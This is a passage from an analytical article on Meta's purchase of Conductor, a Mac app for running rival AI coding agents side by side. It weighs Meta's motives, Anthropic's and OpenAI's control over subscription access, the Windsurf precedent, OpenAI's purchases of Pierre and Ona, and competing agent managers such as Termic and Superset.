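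There is little sign that Meta bought Conductor to equip its own engineers. The team joined the division that makes Meta's AI products, and Holtz promised the public something new to use. If Meta had wanted the app for its staff, it would probably have put the team in charge of internal tools, and perhaps told employees that they would all get the app. Meta's engineers may well benefit from the purchase anyway, and they would be convenient first testers for whatever the team builds.

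### Learning how developers use rival agents

Conductor's users mostly run the two agents that Muse Code has to beat. Records of those sessions would show Meta where its rivals' agents fail, which tasks developers trust them with, and when people switch from one to the other.

Meta's own prices show how much it values data of this kind. Developers who use Muse Spark 1.3 through Meta's API can choose between two versions, priced here per million tokens:

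| What Meta does with the data | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to improve its products | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| Doesn't use it for that | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |

Suppose that in one day the shop's developer has her agents read two million tokens of new text, reread 20 million that Meta has cached from earlier requests, and write 200,000. She would pay $6.35 if she kept her data out of Meta's products, or 28 cents if she didn't. Meta would give up about $6 a day to learn from one fairly busy developer.

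So the motive is believable. But to act on it through Conductor, Meta would have to change the privacy policy, collect more data from the app or drop the promise not to train on users' data, and it hasn't announced any of these steps. The promise rules out the most valuable use of the data. Conductor also lacks much of the data, because its servers hold only the chats of cloud users, who were probably a small minority.

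Meta can still learn a lot without reading anybody's chats. Counts of which agents people start would be useful, and the promise doesn't cover them. The ten people who joined Meta also remember sixteen months of complaints, bug reports and feature requests about using Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, so Meta gained some of that knowledge whether or not it was looking for it.

### Keeping Conductor from a competitor

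Meta may have bought Conductor to keep a competitor from buying it. OpenAI announced its own purchase of a developer-tools startup on the same day, which gives this idea some appeal. If Anthropic or OpenAI had bought Conductor, it could have made the app work only with its own agent, and Muse Code would have lost a place where developers might try it.

The case for a defensive purchase is otherwise weak. Neither Meta nor Holtz has mentioned another bidder. Paying more than the business seemed to be worth would also suggest a defensive purchase, but no price has been published. Owning Conductor also doesn't deny Anthropic or OpenAI much, because Claude Code can already create its own worktrees, other companies sell agent managers, and a rival could build its own.

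Meta's treatment of the app doesn't look defensive either. Under the original plan, Conductor was going to keep adding new models, including those of Meta's competitors, during its remaining months. Since the reversal, it has continued to help developers use Claude Code and Codex. If Meta had wanted to hinder its rivals, it could have let the app close.

### Meta's other AI deals

Meta has used acquisitions and hiring to expand into several kinds of AI product since the summer of 2025. It acquired PlayAI, which made AI voice models, in July 2025 and Limitless, which made a pendant that records and summarises conversations, in December, according to Social Media Today. Between those acquisitions, it partnered with the image generator Midjourney.

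Meta's purchase of Manus was on a different scale. Manus sold an agent that could browse the web, do research and write software, and it had revenue of roughly $125 million a year. Meta planned to go on serving those customers. Manus had begun in China before moving to Singapore, and Meta said that no Chinese owners would keep a share, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). The deal still needed government approval at the time, so Meta's plans are weak evidence of how it treats products it owns, but they do show that it can value an existing business as well as the staff.

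Dreamer, the agent startup whose team moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs in March 2026, resembles Conductor more closely. Its product had been in beta for about a month and had thousands of users, according to The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions*. The founders had shown it to Zuckerberg and Friedman and found that both shared their hope that billions of people would one day make software for their own needs.

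The Dreamer and Conductor deals differ in what Meta got besides the people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Dreamer remained a separate legal company and gave Meta a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Dreamer could therefore license it to others as well. Meta evidently knew how to hire a startup's team without buying the company, yet with Conductor it also took the product's name. That suggests Meta saw at least some use for the product from the start, even though the first announcement gave users little reason to think so.

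The earlier purchases also suggest that Holtz's "next interface" means more than a tool for programmers. PlayAI's voices, Limitless's pendant and Dreamer's agent builder had little to do with professional programming, and each offered ordinary people a new way to use AI. Friedman, one of the two executives Holtz said his team would work with, liked Dreamer's idea of software that anyone could make.

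## Can an app that runs rivals' agents last under one AI company?

Conductor lets the online shop's developer have Claude Code fix a bug and Codex check the fix in one app. Its new owner, Meta, sells Muse Code, which competes with both. Conductor could lose its mix of agents if Meta pushed users towards Muse Code, or if Anthropic and OpenAI decided against having their agents in a competitor's app.

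Users would see Meta's choices in the app and could leave in response. Anthropic could impose a restriction with little warning, and neither Meta nor users could do much about it.

### How Meta could favour Muse Code

Conductor kept adding competitors' models after the sale. The release that announced the deal on 4 November also added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. On 9 November, the day Anthropic published its results for Claude Fable 5.2, Conductor added that model too. But both releases came within a week of the sale, so they are weak evidence of what Meta will want in 2027.

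In its announcement, Conductor promised local users new models until early 2027 but didn't say whose. In its later note cancelling the shutdown, it didn't promise to keep supporting any particular agent.

Meta could favour its own agent, Muse Code, and still leave Claude Code and the others in the menu. It could make Muse Code the default for new chats or offer free use of it with the app. Conductor already sets default models. It made GPT-6.1 Sol the default for Codex in September and Opus 5.5 the default Claude model for new users in October. Many people probably never change such settings.

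Neglect of a rival's agent would be harder to spot. Conductor ships its own copy of Claude Code, which it updated on 2, 15 and 23 October and 9 November. If those updates began to arrive months late while Muse Code's came promptly, Claude Code would work worse in Conductor than in a terminal, and some users would blame Anthropic.

Meta also has good reasons to keep letting users choose their agent. Conductor's users mainly run Claude Code and Codex, so an app that ran only Muse Code would be much less useful to them. Those who run Conductor locally could switch to another app in an afternoon because their code is in ordinary Git branches. If Meta removed Claude Code, it would drive away many of the people it might hope to win over.

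### What Anthropic and OpenAI control

When the shop's developer enters a prompt for Claude Code in Conductor, the app starts Claude Code, which is Anthropic's program, on her Mac and passes it the prompt. Claude Code sends the request to Anthropic's servers with a credential that identifies her account. The servers check the credential, run the model and count the tokens. Claude Code uses the model's replies to edit her files, and Conductor displays the result.

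Anthropic therefore controls the program, the credentials it accepts and the price. The credential can be an API key or a subscription login.

The *Legal and compliance* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation reserves subscription logins for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". Anthropic says developers who build products on Claude should use API keys or a supported cloud provider. It doesn't let them offer a Claude.ai login in their own apps or route requests through a subscriber's plan on the subscriber's behalf.

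Whether Conductor complies depends on what counts as ordinary use of Claude Code. The developer signs in to Anthropic's program, not to Conductor, and that program makes the request. But Conductor is another company's product, and it adds its own instructions to the prompts her subscription covers. A subscription login would be harder to defend in Conductor Cloud, where Claude Code runs on a machine that Conductor supplies.

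Termic, a free competitor, claims that Conductor runs Claude through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents into other software. Anthropic says developers who use this kit should use API keys. Termic has an interest in making Conductor look bad, and its comparison lists Conductor as paid, although the Mac app is free. But if the claim about the kit is right, Conductor's access to Claude is less secure than many of its users probably realise.

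Anthropic has been hesitant about this rule. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, developers were furious when Anthropic spelled it out in its documentation, and the company then said nothing was changing. Many tools rely on subscription logins, including NanoClaw, whose setup works in the way the rule forbids. Vexa, another software maker, copied the rule into its own documentation on 9 July 2026. The current wording is nearly the same but adds Anthropic's Ultra plan to the list. Anthropic could therefore act against Conductor without writing a new rule.

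Anthropic could also make outside apps more expensive without banning them. According to PulseAugur, which aggregates AI news, Anthropic planned to count automated use and third-party agents against a separate monthly allowance from 15 June 2026. Termic puts the allowance at $20, $100 or $200. As an invented example, say the shop's developer has a $100 allowance and runs three agents that each use $5 a day. If she ran them in a terminal, they would count towards her plan's ordinary limits, but in an app that falls under the new system, the $100 would run out on the seventh working day.

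Anthropic announced this change months before Meta bought Conductor, so it can't have been aimed at Meta. But the price difference gives subscribers a reason to choose Claude Code's own interface over an agent manager, whoever owns it.

OpenAI has been more welcoming. Its September partnership with Conductor gave ChatGPT subscribers an approved way to use their plans in the app. But OpenAI may be able to withdraw that approval easily. A sign-in service normally identifies the app asking for access, so OpenAI could presumably block Conductor without affecting anyone else. The partnership was only five weeks old when Meta bought Conductor, and its terms aren't public.

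If either company withdrew its subscription login, developers could still use API keys. Anthropic allows these in outside products and also lets developers reach Claude through cloud companies. In October, Conductor fixed a bug affecting users of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so some of its users apparently reach Claude that way. Anthropic seems unlikely to close these routes too, since that would mean turning away paying customers because of the app they had chosen. But heavy users who lost the subscription login would probably pay more, perhaps enough to make them switch to Anthropic's interface.

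### Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic has previously restricted an app's access to its models over a possible change of owner. In spring 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, an AI code editor, for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

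OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, the coding company behind the FrontierCode benchmark, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf then regained access to Claude.

Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude before OpenAI owned any of the company, so Conductor's users had reason to worry when they heard about Meta's purchase. But Windsurf bought access to Claude and resold it as part of its own subscription, so Anthropic could cut off that access by restricting a single customer, whereas Conductor's users have their own accounts. Even during the restrictions, Windsurf's users could use Claude with their own API keys, which is already one of the normal ways to pay for it in Conductor. Conductor added Claude Fable 5.2 five days after the sale, so Anthropic evidently hadn't imposed similar restrictions by then.

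Cursor, another AI code editor, would be a closer parallel if reports that SpaceX has taken it over are right. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so Cursor would be offering models that compete with its owner's. In July 2026 Conductor added a model labelled "Cursor Grok 4.5", which came with Cursor's agent. The label suggests that Cursor and xAI were working closely together, but it doesn't confirm that SpaceX owns Cursor.

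An owner could easily use an automatic setting, which chooses a model for the user, to send work to its own models without removing anyone else's. Conductor's notes contain no evidence that Cursor has done this. A fair test would be to check whether new Claude and GPT models take longer to reach Cursor than they did before the reported change of owner.

### OpenAI's purchases of Pierre and Ona

On the day of the Conductor news, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes developer tools based on Git. Pierre's Code Storage keeps code and tracks its history. The company also makes three open-source libraries for displaying code: Trees for finding files in a project, Diffs for viewing changes and Highlights for colouring code as someone types. Codex already uses Trees and Diffs, according to Cornelißen.

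OpenAI has also built Pando, a system for recording changes when agents and developers work in parallel, and plans to develop it further with Pierre. Cornelißen argues that Git reaches its limits when several agents create and merge branches at the same time. Git can handle three bug fixes at once, since large projects routinely have far more branches, but the claim may well be true for hundreds of agents. If Codex came to work best with Pando, Conductor would have to support Pando alongside Git worktrees or offer its users a poorer version of Codex.

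OpenAI had announced another purchase, of Ona, on 11 June. Ona provides microVMs, small virtual machines that keep each agent's work separate. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports that Ona saves an agent's progress every ten minutes and lets a task continue after the developer closes her laptop. Customers can also run Ona's control software in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. This is useful to banks and hospitals, which may not be allowed to give that control to an outside supplier.

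Ona therefore does much the same job as Conductor Cloud, while Pierre works mainly on storing and displaying code. With Conductor, Meta got an app for managing several agents, which is not the main purpose of either Ona or Pierre. OpenAI had less need to buy such an app because it already had its Codex app.

OpenAI did not disclose a price for either company. The Pierre deal still needed regulatory approval as of 5 November, and it is unclear whether either purchase has closed.

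Pierre's open-source projects are supposed to stay open, so other agent managers, including one owned by Meta, could keep using Diffs. An open licence protects the existing code, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to add features its competitors need.

### The other ways to run agents in parallel

A developer who distrusts Meta has plenty of alternatives. Claude Code can create its own worktrees, and OpenAI released the Codex app in February 2026 to run several Codex agents at once. Superset and Termic are independent agent managers that run agents from different companies. The details for these two are from August 2026:

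| Tool | Agents it runs | How it separates them | Platform | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | A fixed list that includes Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode | Worktrees, or remote machines in the cloud | Mac, with an iPhone app | Proprietary |
| Superset | Any that run in a terminal | Worktrees | Mac | Source available |
| Termic | Any that run in a terminal | Worktrees, with an optional sandbox on a Mac | Mac and Linux | Open source |
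| Claude Code | Claude Code | Worktrees, if the user asks for them | Mac, Linux and Windows | Proprietary |
| Codex app | Codex | Worktrees and a sandbox | Mac and Windows | Proprietary |

Superset and Termic can support so many agents because they start each one as an ordinary terminal program. Users of these apps can often add a new agent themselves when a company releases one. Conductor supports fewer agents but builds more features for each one. Since late September, for example, its users have been able to redirect Cursor's agent while it is working, and the app shows how much of a Claude plan they have used.

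Termic can be more secure than local Conductor because its optional sandbox lets an agent write only to its own worktree and a few other folders, such as those for settings and downloaded packages. The sandbox always blocks the folders that hold server keys and Amazon passwords, and it lets agents connect only to approved websites. When it's on, Termic turns off the agents' own requests for permission, so a developer running four agents has fewer prompts to click through. But the approved sites include GitHub, so an agent could still upload code to the wrong repository. The sandbox also doesn't work on Linux or Windows.

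The licences matter if someone buys one of these tools. Termic uses the AGPL, which lets anyone copy and change the code as long as they share their changes on the same terms when they distribute it. If a buyer stopped working on Termic, other developers could continue from the last public version. Superset uses the Elastic License, which lets people read and modify the code but not sell it as a hosted service. That would give its users some protection if a new owner closed the project.

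One person builds Termic and asks for sponsorship, so its users have more reason to fear that the developer will lose interest than that a company will take it over.

### Can an agent manager stay independent?

AI coding companies are willing to buy the tools used with their agents. In December 2025, before OpenAI's two deals and Meta's purchase of Conductor, Cursor agreed to buy Graphite, which makes software for reviewing code. The companies told Fortune (2025) that Graphite would remain an independent product but connect more deeply with Cursor's editor. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, explained the deal by saying he thought code review was becoming a bottleneck, a reason that would also apply to Conductor.

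Competitors may copy the features of companies that stay independent. Anthropic and OpenAI can include parallel sessions at no extra charge because they earn their money from the models. Termic, a free app by a single developer, reproduces much of local Conductor, including worktrees, a diff viewer and Spotlight testing. An independent company therefore has to charge for something that neither the model companies nor a volunteer will provide for free.

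But developers have good reasons to want more than one company's agents. Between 29 September and 9 November, Conductor added GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who used only OpenAI's models would have missed half of them. Some developers also have one company's model review code written by another's. Employers may want a second supplier in case the first raises its prices or has an outage.

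Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to meet this demand in their own apps, which leaves room for an agent manager. It's unclear how much people would pay for one, since they can switch models without it. The shop's developer could open the tax bug's folder in two terminal windows, fix the bug with Claude Code in one and ask Codex to review the fix in the other. An agent manager would save her some trouble.

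Independent agent managers will therefore probably survive, because they are cheap to make and people want them. It is much less certain that one could earn enough to satisfy investors who had put in $24 million. Conductor's sale doesn't settle this, because the company had been charging for its cloud service for only about three months.

Meta can afford to run Conductor without making a profit, but Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to shut out an independent agent manager. For now, they earn money from people who run their agents in Conductor, so they have a reason not to restrict it. They would have more reason to do so if their customers began switching to Muse Code inside the app.
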